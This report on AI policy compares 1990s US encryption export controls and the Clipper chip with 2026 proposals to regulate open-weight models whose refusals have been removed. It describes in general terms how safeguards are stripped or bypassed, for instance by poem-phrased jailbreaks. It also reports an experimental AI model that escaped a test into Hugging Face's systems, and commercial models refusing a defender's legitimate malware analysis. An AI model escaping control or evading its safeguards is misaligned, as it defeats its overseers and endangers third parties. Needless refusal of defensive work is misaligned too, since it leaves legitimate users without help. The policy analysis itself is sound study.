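# Lessons from Encryption Policy for Regulating Open-Weight AI Models With Their Safeguards Removed

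## Encryption, open model weights and what is being compared

For much of the 1990s, the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad by requiring licences to export encryption products. It also pressed manufacturers to build in a way for police and intelligence agencies to read encrypted messages. By 2000 it had largely abandoned both efforts.

People now cite that episode, often called the first crypto war, in a dispute over AI models that anyone can download. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb. Other people alter the models so that they stop refusing, and post the altered copies online. Some conclude from the encryption record that a government that tries to prevent this will fail again and do damage in the process. Others think the two technologies differ too much for the record to be a guide.

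### Keys and key length

Encryption scrambles data with a mathematical procedure, and anyone with the right key, which is a number, can unscramble it. The procedure can be public. If it is well designed, someone without the key can do no better than try keys until one works, which cryptographers call brute force. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compared that person to a burglar at a safe with a good lock, who can't hear the mechanism and has to dial every combination.

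The number of possible keys depends on the key's length in bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number.

- 40 bits allow 2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776 keys, or about 1.1 trillion.
- 56 bits allow 2^56 keys, or about 72 quadrillion. That is 2^16 = 65,536 times as many as 40 bits allow.

Search time grows by the same factor. Blaze and colleagues estimated the cost of a search using chips on sale in late 1995. Someone with $10,000 of equipment would find a 40-bit key in 12 minutes on average, after trying about half the possible keys. A 56-bit key would take the same equipment a year and a half, or roughly 12 minutes multiplied by 65,536. A 128-bit key would take about 7 billion trillion years.

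Yet a longer key costs its user almost nothing, because a computer does little more work to encrypt with 128 bits than with 40. So when US rules held most mass-market exports to 40 bits, manufacturers saved no money by shipping the weaker product. They shipped it because of the rule, and people called the result export-grade encryption. (Accounts of the period also mention 512-bit export keys, which sound far stronger. They belong to public-key systems, in which the ability to encrypt does not bring with it the ability to decrypt. Attackers know mathematical shortcuts against these systems, so the keys have to be ten or more times as long to give the same security.)

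The 1996 estimates came from seven experts hired by the Business Software Alliance, a trade body with an interest in the subject, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). The text apparently came out of a single day's meeting. But their arithmetic proved sound. The experts had estimated that an attacker with $300,000 would take an average of 19 days to find a 56-bit key with off-the-shelf chips and 3 hours with custom ones. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours on a machine that cost less than $250,000, as Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* recounts. The group was somewhat lucky, because it found the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities.

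The government's wish to read what others encrypted led to two kinds of policy, export controls and key escrow. An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad or to a foreign person. The control that the Commerce Department applied to two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026 therefore covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Key escrow is a system in which a custodian holds copies of decryption keys so that the government can obtain them with legal authority. The best-known attempt was the Clipper chip of 1993.

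### Weights, and where the safeguards sit

A trained AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets these numbers, and running the model means calculating with them. The weights are the product itself, not a key that unlocks it, and anyone who has the file can run the model and change it.

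An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source," but Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, notes that the term is imprecise because developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Its developer therefore keeps control after release and can alter the model, narrow access to it, shut it off, and watch what each customer does (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). Once the weights are published, the developer loses this control over the published copy. The same model can exist in both forms at once, so a company may offer an open-weight model from its own servers with every precaution while someone else runs the identical file at home without any safeguards.

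Developers put safeguards in two places, one of which is the model's weights. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings. In another, the developer devises attacks on the model and trains it to resist them. The resulting tendency to refuse is part of the weights file and is copied with it.

Other safeguards are separate software around the model. Filters screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, while monitoring detects suspicious patterns of use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers combine these measures so that one may work where another fails. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave this software out, so that only the model's trained refusals remain. They can do this even if the developer published a filter with the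 weights, because the model can run without it.

Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. Users can get forbidden answers from chatbots through clever phrasing, such as writing a request as a poem. A provider that notices such a trick can train the model against it or add a filter, and the new defence then applies to every user.

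Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model means changing the weights themselves so that the model stops refusing requests. Anyone who later runs that copy can get answers without specially worded prompts. People share these models under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated"; this report calls them safety-removed models. Thousands are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Much of their spread is redistribution by people who repackage and repost altered models they had no part in making.

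Removing a model's safeguards exposes abilities it already had but was trained to withhold, rather than adding new ones. The altered copy will write a working cyberattack that the original refused to write, but only if the original was able to write one. The copy may perform slightly worse than the original, because the alteration can damage other abilities. The original's abilities therefore limit what the copy can do, and that limit rises with each stronger release. Developers can leave less to expose by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Users can also train a downloaded model further on harmful material, which may add abilities the original lacked. This goes beyond removing safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues note that people have done both to numerous open-weight models.

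### The parts of the two disputes

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Open-weight models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated, or proposed for regulation | Encryption software and hardware, by key length | Files of model weights, above all copies without refusals |
| Who publishes it | Software companies and individual programmers | AI developers, many of them Chinese; then other people who alter and repost the files |
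| What the state wants | Encryption it can break, or a key it can obtain | Refusals that stay in place |
| Who can comply | Companies that sell openly and need licences | Developers before release, and websites that host the files; hardly anyone who already has a copy |
| Who is harmed | Users, if encryption is weak; victims of crimes that police cannot investigate, if it is strong | Third parties, if refusals come off; people with legitimate work, if refusals stay on |

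The table makes the state look more single-minded about AI than it is. In the 1990s the US government had a declared policy on encryption and enforced it. The government's new voluntary risk reviews of AI models appeared to leave out open-weight models, and Tech Policy Press argued in August 2026 that they should be included. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) found that both Washington and Beijing were preparing to restrict such models, but he attributed the American plan to blacklist some Chinese companies to a wish to protect investment in American ones. The government came closest to insisting on refusals in the June 2026 order on two hosted models, which cited a possible way around their safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Lawfare. "Refusals that stay in place" is therefore a fair description of what many officials and legislators say they want, but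 not of any rule now in force for open weights.

A safety-removed model also differs from 1990s encryption software in who makes it. Phil Zimmermann wrote the encryption program PGP and released it himself. A safety-removed model is usually the work of at least two parties with opposed intentions, a company that trained the model to refuse certain requests and a stranger who removed those refusals. A rule aimed at the company may fall on one that behaved responsibly, while the stranger may be anonymous and hard to locate. The company is also often abroad. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten models most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

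The two disputes look most alike on the question of who would comply. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption the government could read. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects that law-abiding American companies and researchers would obey a US ban on open weights, while bad actors abroad would download the files anyway. Tech Policy Press replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument about guns. The reply has some force, because nearly every prohibition binds the law-abiding first, and governments still find some prohibitions worth having. But it doesn't establish how many copies a ban would stop.

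In each dispute, both permitting and restricting the technology can cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. WYSU describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" model. It also reports that security researchers have legitimate uses for models without refusals, and that police might simulate attacks with them. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial American models to analyse the malicious code. Hall writes that those models refused some of the requests and that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

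### The reversal

In the 1990s the dispute was over encryption software such as PGP, which was itself a protection, and the state wanted it to be weak or openable. Today the dispute is over tools that remove a protection, the model's refusals, which the state wants kept in place. These are circumvention tools, meaning software made to remove or get around a technical protection.

The state has switched sides, but more fundamentally, the two protections serve different people. Encryption protects the person who uses it, whereas a model's refusals protect other people from the user. Someone who encrypts a message therefore wants the encryption to hold and guards the key, but someone who downloads a model to get a forbidden answer wants the refusal to fail and has a full copy of the model to modify. An attacker without the key to an encrypted message is left trying possible keys, and a 128-bit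 key has enough bits to make that infeasible. No one has found an equivalent way to stop someone who has the model from removing its refusals.

As a result, the 1990s slogan "Do not weaken a protection that people rely on", which was used against the government, would now support the government's position. People who would have agreed about encryption in 1995 can disagree about open-weight models without either side being inconsistent. Some may favour durable refusals because, like strong encryption, they keep people safe from others, while others may favour the freedom to remove a model's safeguards because they think people should decide what the software on their own computers does.

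Two narrower comparisons still hold despite this reversal. The comparison with export controls concerns distribution. It covers whether a government can keep a file away from people once copies exist, how much depends on foreign availability (the extent to which people can get the item from suppliers in other countries), and how the attempt harms the country that makes it. For these questions it hardly matters whether the file adds a protection or lacks one, because people copy it in the same way. Size matters more, since PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, while the largest open-weight models are too large to run on any home machine.

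Key escrow and trained refusals are both controls built into a product that serve someone else more than the user. Clipper's escrow feature would have served the government, and refusals serve third parties. Either control works only if people choose the product that has it and leave the control intact. Coin Center strongly emphasizes this similarity and describes AI safety rules as binding defenders while attackers go free, which fits Hugging Face's experience. But escrow also created a new danger for buyers, because a thief who got hold of the stored keys could read their messages. A refusal doesn't expose the user to outsiders in this way, and the user loses only the answer.

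Evidence about one comparison is of little use for judging the other. If encryption software got past the export rules, that bears on whether model weights will get past similar rules, but not on whether developers can make refusals hard to remove. Likewise, what happened to the Clipper chip is weak evidence about whether a website would slow the spread of safety-removed models by taking them down.

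### Dates from both disputes

- **1991:** Phil Zimmermann's PGP spreads over the internet.
- **April 1993:** The White House announces Clipper, an encryption chip with escrowed keys.
- **November 1996:** President Clinton moves commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls.
- **July 1998:** The Electronic Frontier Foundation breaks a 56-bit key in 56 hours.
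- **January 2000:** The Commerce Department lets companies export most commercial encryption, whatever the key length, after a review.
- **April 2026:** Members of the US House of Representatives watch a demonstration of safety-removed models, as WYSU notes.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department puts Anthropic's hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control, and lifts the order on 30 June, by the record of Digital Policy Alert (2026).
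- **27 July 2026:** The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its model Kimi K3.

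## Three views of what the encryption fights teach

After the Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered banning American companies from running Chinese-made models, as Matthew Petti recounts in Reason, a libertarian magazine. AI companies, chipmakers and policy researchers soon took public positions on open weights, and most fall into three groups. The first holds that controls on published software fail, as the encryption controls did, and burden only those who obey them. The second holds that a model can do harm that no cipher could and that nobody can undo its release, so the decision whether to release it has to come beforehand. The third accepts that regulators can't control a published file and wants rules for the companies that host and run it.

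The opponents of controls are the ones who argue from the encryption fights. Dario Amodei doesn't mention encryption in the statement on open weights that Anthropic, the company he runs, published on 27 July 2026. Neither does Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with the council's president, Michael Froman (2026), nor Hadley, who wants duties for hosting companies. The lessons this report draws from encryption on their premises are therefore inferences, and they might draw different ones.

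### Controls on published software fail

Anuradha Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, recalls ordering a CD of the operating system OpenBSD from Sri Lanka about 25 years ago. It came with a T-shirt that had the complete source code of an encryption program printed on the back. A programmer in Germany had written the code, which US law would have classed as a weapon if it had been written in the United States. Weeraman concludes that strong encryption was available abroad anyway, so the controls bound only American vendors and their overseas customers.

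Opponents of controls on open weights reason in the same way. They argue that a file anyone can copy will reach anyone who wants it, particularly if people in other countries can produce it too. A rule against the file would then affect only people who obey rules. These include the companies and researchers who defend computer systems, so the rule would leave them worse equipped than their attackers.

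Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, argues that the Clipper chip shows that a defensive tool with deliberate limits eventually loses to an offensive tool without them. Its modern example is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by an OpenAI model. After American models refused to help, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model that ran on its own machines, so the attack data and stolen credentials never had to leave them.

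The incident is weaker evidence for Coin Center's position than Coin Center suggests. It shows that open weights can be valuable to a defender, but it leaves open whether defenders need models without refusals, because Coin Center doesn't describe the Chinese model as an altered copy. The attack also supports the other side. Lawfare points out that OpenAI had switched off its model's safeguards to measure the model's abilities, so the break-in shows what a capable model can do without safeguards.

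*From PGP to Mythos*, a TechCrunch article by Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), groups the June 2026 export order against Anthropic with the action against PGP. Its subtitle calls this a history of export controls "that didn't stop anyone." That is fair for PGP, but the Anthropic order did stop people. Joe Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign. A government could do this to Anthropic's models with one letter, but not to PGP, because the models ran on a single company's service.

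The order is better evidence of the harm controls can do. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that the models were down for 18 days, and argues that this helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives. The shutdown also showed foreign customers that Washington could shut off American AI. A control can do this sort of damage whether or not it works, so this would be true even if export controls had kept strong encryption from many people.

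The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws a milder lesson from the record. It describes a cycle in which officials discover a misuse, treat the technology itself as the threat and try to prohibit it too early. Its examples are encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, neither of which ended in an outright ban. But a government may drop a prohibition because it is unpopular or expensive, so the absence of a ban doesn't show that one would have failed.

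Coin Center also argues that, whether or not controls work, governments should punish bad conduct instead of controlling everyone's tools in advance. It concedes that open AI, like strong encryption, will empower criminals as well as dissidents, but it thinks concentrated power is more dangerous than a handful of criminal syndicates. This is a judgement about how much harm a small group can do. It was reasonable for encryption, because a scrambled message hurts nobody by itself, but it would be much harder to defend for a tool that helped a small group start a pandemic.

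On this view, governments should allow publication and prosecute misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that they should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. Coin Center wants the United States to compete by building its own open models.

Several findings would count against these conclusions. If the export controls delayed strong encryption by years, their collapse would look less like a failure, since delay may be all that a government wants. If the best open-weight models stay too large for most attackers to run, not all attackers will have models that defenders lack. Foreign supply might also shrink. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Beijing has announced draft export controls that signal a possible turn away from open weights. If someone used a model with its safeguards removed to cause many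 deaths, prosecution afterwards would be a poor substitute for prevention.

### The industry letter

The most prominent defence of open weights in 2026 is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies dated 24 July. The first version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google soon joined, and by the following Tuesday the letter had 77 signatories, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Anthropic and Amazon had still not signed.

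The signatories use open-source software as their precedent and never mention encryption. They write that open-source pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and that such software now supports most of the internet. They expect open weights to lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models." They don't mention China either, as CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) remarks, although Kimi K3 had prompted the campaign.

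The letter favours the same policy as Coin Center but needs different evidence. It argues that openness does good, whereas the lesson drawn from encryption is that control fails. In the letter's account of the 1980s, companies that guarded their own code opposed openness. No government was trying to keep open-source software off people's computers, so the software's success can't show whether a ban would have worked.

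The comparison with software has another weakness. The signatories write that open-source software has shown transparency can be more secure than obscurity. That worked partly because programmers could read the code and find the flaws. McGuire told Froman that it is virtually impossible to tell how a model would behave just by looking at its weights. Outsiders can still run tests on an open-weight model that a hosted model's provider might not allow, and the signatories rely on such tests, but testers find only the behaviour they thought to test for.

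The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength.

### The decision has to come before release

Amodei draws a different conclusion from the same fact. In his statement for Anthropic, he writes that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He therefore wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological attacks, and whether it has alignment problems, meaning that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

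Petti, in Reason, treats this as part of a campaign to eliminate people's freedom to choose their models, and describes the demand as testing every model before release. Amodei's proposal is narrower. He praises industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also denies that Anthropic has ever advocated banning open-weight models.

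Amodei rejects a ban on Chinese models. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Coin Center could have made the same argument, but it concludes that the government should leave the tools alone, while Amodei concludes that the government should examine them earlier.

He also disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. This is the strongest reason to distinguish models from encryption, which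 could hide the messages of people planning an attack but couldn't supply expertise they lacked.

McGuire has a similar worry about hacking. He told Froman that the risk from removing safeguards could become significant once open-weight models match Anthropic's Mythos, which can hack companies autonomously.

If these people are right about the danger, the main lesson of encryption is that any restriction has to come before release. PGP could not be recalled once people had copied it, so a government that wanted to stop it would have had to act before Phil Zimmermann released it. Someone who thinks a future model will be far more dangerous than PGP can accept everything Coin Center says about copying and treat it as a reason to decide sooner.

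But the encryption fights also showed that other countries can supply what one country withholds, which is an unwelcome lesson for this side. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to be effective and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Without such an agreement, an American test would not affect Kimi K3's successors. His other two proposals, which would partly compensate, are to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones (distillation).

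Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails its test. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective without a ban on the models that fail, so someone must find a way to restrict access to dangerous open-weight models. This seems right. A test that could never delay a release might produce useful information, but it wouldn't affect whether the model is released. Amodei's denial therefore applies only to a ban on all open-weight models. His proposal would still allow a government to stop particular ones, and would be of little use otherwise. Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also prefers mandatory safety testing for every model to a ban based on country of origin.

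McGuire does want a ban based on origin. He would bar American businesses from using Chinese AI companies' online services, bar American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, and use export controls to stop anyone in the world from running those models on American chips. Individuals who download a Chinese model would face no penalty, and American open-weight models would be exempt.

McGuire's rules don't match his warning about safeguards. Strangers can strip the refusals from both American and Chinese open-weight models, but his rules would not apply to the American ones. The rules better fit his other concern, that Chinese models may insert vulnerabilities into the code they write for American companies. He predicts that the United States will apply the same pre-release safety rules to dangerous open models in general as to closed ones.

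Amodei names some of the evidence that would count against his position. He says that testing should settle whether open models pose an increased risk, and he mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that may make open weights safer. If developers could make refusals hard to remove, releasing a model would be less risky. The case for testing would also weaken if capable open models turned out to add little to the harm people could already do with other tools.

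The tests might mislead if a developer runs them with the model's refusals in place, because they show little about the copies that others will soon run without those refusals. Hadley proposes that anyone about to publish the weights of a leading model should first try to remove its safeguards and publish the outcome. If removal succeeds and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release, or no release at all, may be the right response. He knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

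### The services are still within reach

Hadley also has proposals for the period after release, and Khawam shares their premise. He accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but holds that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are places where many users depend on a few companies.

The case for chokepoints is strongest for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), and McGuire notes that it needs sophisticated AI chips in the cloud, almost all of them from American companies. Many people can download the file, but most who want to use it will have to rent the machines or pay someone who already runs it. Governments can regulate the companies that provide these services because they have addresses and customers.

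The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* makes a broader version of the argument. It suggests that Washington overestimates the long-term value of denying China chips and gives too little attention to the points where AI systems interact with the outside world, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools. Hadley thinks several kinds of companies should have duties, including websites that store models, suppliers of computing power, and inference providers, which run models for paying customers. He wants inference providers in particular to make proportionate checks on customers who run models with their safeguards removed at scale.

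Hadley nonetheless counts open models among the most valuable developments in the field, because they let institutions run capable systems on their own infrastructure and under their own law. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers (2026) raise the same consideration, which they call digital sovereignty. They ask what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect that sovereignty.

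The encryption record gives this position some support that Coin Center's version leaves out. The export rules didn't stop PGP, a free program, from spreading, but companies with products to sell obeyed them and shipped export-grade versions abroad. Coin Center could answer that these companies sold weak encryption to ordinary customers, which is the harm it complains of. Whether an AI rule would do similar harm depends on what it requires. A duty to investigate a suspicious customer needn't make the model worse for other customers, but a duty to block whole subjects might leave a company in Hugging Face's position without help.

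Truth on the Market combines the two positions. It proposes dropping failed export controls and focusing on the firms that provide access to models. The two positions are compatible, because someone can think that a published file can't be controlled but that the companies hosting it commercially can.

Evidence that people can get around chokepoints would count against relying on them. Hadley himself regards a model's size as a logistical barrier that falls when someone with enough machines decides to serve it. A company in a permissive country could offer a model with its safeguards removed to anyone with an account. People could run smaller models at home without a host, so relying on chokepoints fails if models of that size become good enough to do serious harm.

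Using a chokepoint can also block more people than intended. The June order was meant to keep foreign persons from using two models, but it cut off everyone, including Americans. If the R Street Institute is right about how customers reacted, a government that uses a chokepoint also gives foreigners a reason to find suppliers outside its reach.

### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on selling access to closed models, and free alternatives threaten that business. Reason puts open-weight models at around 80 per cent of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, but the figure suggests that buyers switch readily. In 2026 Anthropic had particular reason to care about its prospects, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it began doing on 19 November.

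David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses the developers of closed models of regulatory capture, in which established companies support rules that keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports his accusation and agrees that these companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open weights. An exemption for less capable models would protect most startups from this effect, but not a company that gives away models as strong as Anthropic's.

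That article appeared on 22 July, when OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side. OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was now alone in defending a business model that all three companies still depended on. A company's position on open weights therefore doesn't depend only on what it sells.

The letter's other signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, so it gains when thousands of organisations run their own, and McGuire's plan would forbid some of its customers to use its chips as they wish. Hugging Face distributes open models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, many of which build on cheap models. In a separate letter to the administration, nearly 200 startups called Chinese open-weight models a critical resource for small developers, according to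 CEPA's *AI Confusion*. Chinese developers also have a commercial interest in open models. They give the weights away, sell the products around them and profit from the customers' dependence, a strategy that *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares to that of the telecoms company Huawei.

The people outside these companies also have some stake in the outcome. Coin Center represents a field whose developers want to write software that no government can control, and it says openly that AI and cryptocurrency are part of the same fight. Hadley directs the benchmark that his organisation built to test models for terrorist misuse, and the published tests by subject specialists that he calls for would create demand for work like his own.

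Many of the people and companies in this debate have a stake in the outcome, so their most credible statements are those that go against their own interests. Companies that publish or distribute open weights have signed a letter admitting that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Amodei says that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies, presumably including his own, from competition, but he still opposes it as useless against misuse. Both statements deserve more trust than either side's predictions about whether attackers or defenders will benefit.

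### The questions that divide them

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a developer can't recall published weights. Most also reject a ban on open-weight models as a class, and McGuire says nobody in Washington is pushing for one. They disagree about the following questions.

1. Can anyone usefully contain a model after its release? Recall is impossible, but delay might not be. Coin Center expects a file to spread as encryption did. McGuire and Khawam see an opening in the machines and services that a large model needs. The answer depends on how quickly altered copies spread, who can run them, and whether a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare.

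2. Can a control built into the product last, and whom does it burden? Coin Center puts refusals in the same class as Clipper, as limits that honest users live with and attackers avoid. Hadley hopes for refusals that nobody could remove without ruining the model, but says that no developer of open-weight models has convincingly demonstrated them. If someone did, the argument for blocking releases would lose much of its force. Defenders with legitimate reasons to handle malicious code might then be worse off, because they too would be unable to remove the refusals.

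3. Is publishing weights a form of speech? If it is, a rule that requires official permission before publication would be a prior restraint, which American courts seldom allow. Ben Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. A ruling that weights are speech would threaten mandatory testing far more than it would threaten duties for cloud companies.

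4. How severe is the harm, and does wide access help attackers or defenders more? The signatories of the industry letter expect defenders to benefit. Amodei fears the reverse, above all in biology. Coin Center's preference for punishment over prevention makes sense only while the worst that a small group can do remains limited. Encryption is of little help here, because it never gave anyone the ability to make a weapon.

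5. Where can a rule take hold? Amodei would apply it to the developer before release, McGuire to chips, cloud companies and business customers, and Hadley to developers and to everyone who stores or runs the model afterwards. Coin Center would apply it only to the person who does the harm. It objects to chokepoints even where they would work, because it thinks lawful technology should be able to exist without a point at which the government can step in.

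## What encryption export controls achieved and what they cost

Until 1983 an American company needed a separate State Department licence for every export of a cryptographic product. The department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Congress later asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. The council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which drew on its committee's conversations with senior officials, identifies two purposes for the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since intelligence officials already accepted that they would be able to read less and less foreign traffic in the long run. The other was to watch and influence what companies built, which was possible because exporters had to show their products to the government first.

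By the 1990s at least, the export controls were therefore meant to delay and influence encryption, not to stop it for good. Any claim that they failed has to be judged against those aims.

### How the licences worked

Companies wanted their products moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence, could refuse one on very general grounds, and could ignore whether foreign sellers offered an equivalent product. No court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only for specific reasons, and had to consider foreign equivalents. For many goods, it didn't require approval at all.

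From 1990 the government moved some mass-market software to the Commerce list case by case. In 1992 it agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, to make the move automatic for programs with 40-bit keys that met certain conditions. The program had to use one of two named ciphers, users had to be unable to alter the encryption, and any public-key system used to exchange keys was limited to 512 bits. To test a product, the State Department sent the company data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product and returned the result, and the product qualified if the result matched the known answer. The department first published these conditions in a newsletter rather than in the government's official register of rules, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

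The government made exceptions for users it trusted or had reason to protect. Products made only for banking could have encryption of any strength, and American companies could generally get licences to use strong encryption in their foreign offices. Products that only checked passwords or detected tampering didn't count as munitions, because they didn't hide any information.

Because of export controls, Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, published one version with 128-bit keys for the United States and Canada and a weaker one with 40-bit keys for the rest of the world. To download the stronger version, people had to declare that they were entitled to it. Many Americans didn't bother and used the export version, so the controls also weakened encryption within the United States.

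The rules treated the same code differently depending on its form. When a program moved to the Commerce list, its source code, which a programmer could read and modify, usually stayed on the Munitions List. In 1994 officials ruled that a textbook containing complete programs for several strong ciphers could be exported freely, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence.

### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

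PGP met none of the conditions for export. Zimmermann's program used 128-bit keys, and he gave it away with its source code without applying for a licence. After its release in June 1991, other people posted it on the internet, and copies were soon abroad.

In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann, and a federal grand jury in California heard evidence. The central legal question, which had not been tested in court, was whether putting a program on a computer in the United States, from which foreigners could copy it, counted as exporting it. The investigation lasted about three years, during which Zimmermann faced a possible prison sentence and relied on donations for his legal defence.

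PGP kept spreading. Volunteers outside the United States maintained an international version, and in 1995 MIT Press published the whole source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government could have stopped this only by banning the export of a book, and it didn't try. In 1997, after Zimmermann had founded a company to sell PGP, supporters exported a new version the same way. They legally carried more than 6,000 printed pages out of the United States, and volunteers across Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning them and correcting the errors.

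On 11 January 1996 federal prosecutors announced that they had closed the case and would not charge Zimmermann. They gave no reason, so the case did not clarify what the law meant. It is often described as a defeat for the government, which did fail to contain PGP, but it may have been more effective as a warning to others. Zimmermann had spent three years under investigation for giving away a program, and a company with shareholders would have been less willing to take that risk. It is hard to know how many programs people decided not to release as a result.

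### Keys broken in public

While prosecutors considered Zimmermann's case, outsiders showed how little protection the permitted encryption gave. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the 40-bit key to a message encrypted with Netscape's export version and posted as a challenge. It took him eight days on about 120 workstations and two larger machines. Netscape replied that this was roughly $10,000 worth of computing, and that a thief would have to spend as much again on each new message.

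Netscape had a point about ordinary thieves, since few would pay $10,000 for one credit card number. But Doligez had used general-purpose computers. Blaze and colleagues estimated that $10,000 worth of suitable chips would have found a key every 12 minutes, or about 44,000 a year. They estimated that an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend on custom chips could find a 40-bit key in 0.0002 seconds and a 56-bit key in 12 seconds. The limit therefore suited the government very well, because it kept encryption weak enough for an agency to break in bulk but strong enough that an ordinary criminal could break it only with effort.

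The National Research Council released its report on 30 May 1996. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the committee, and its members came from intelligence, law and computer science, which made the report hard to dismiss as the software industry's view. The committee concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. John Gilmore, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, posted the recommendations to a mailing list the next day in *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996). The first was that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, and another was that export controls should be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated." The committee wanted companies to be free to export DES, the US government's standard cipher for civilian use, which has a 56-bit key. It also recommended more research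 funding and penalties for using encryption in a crime, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

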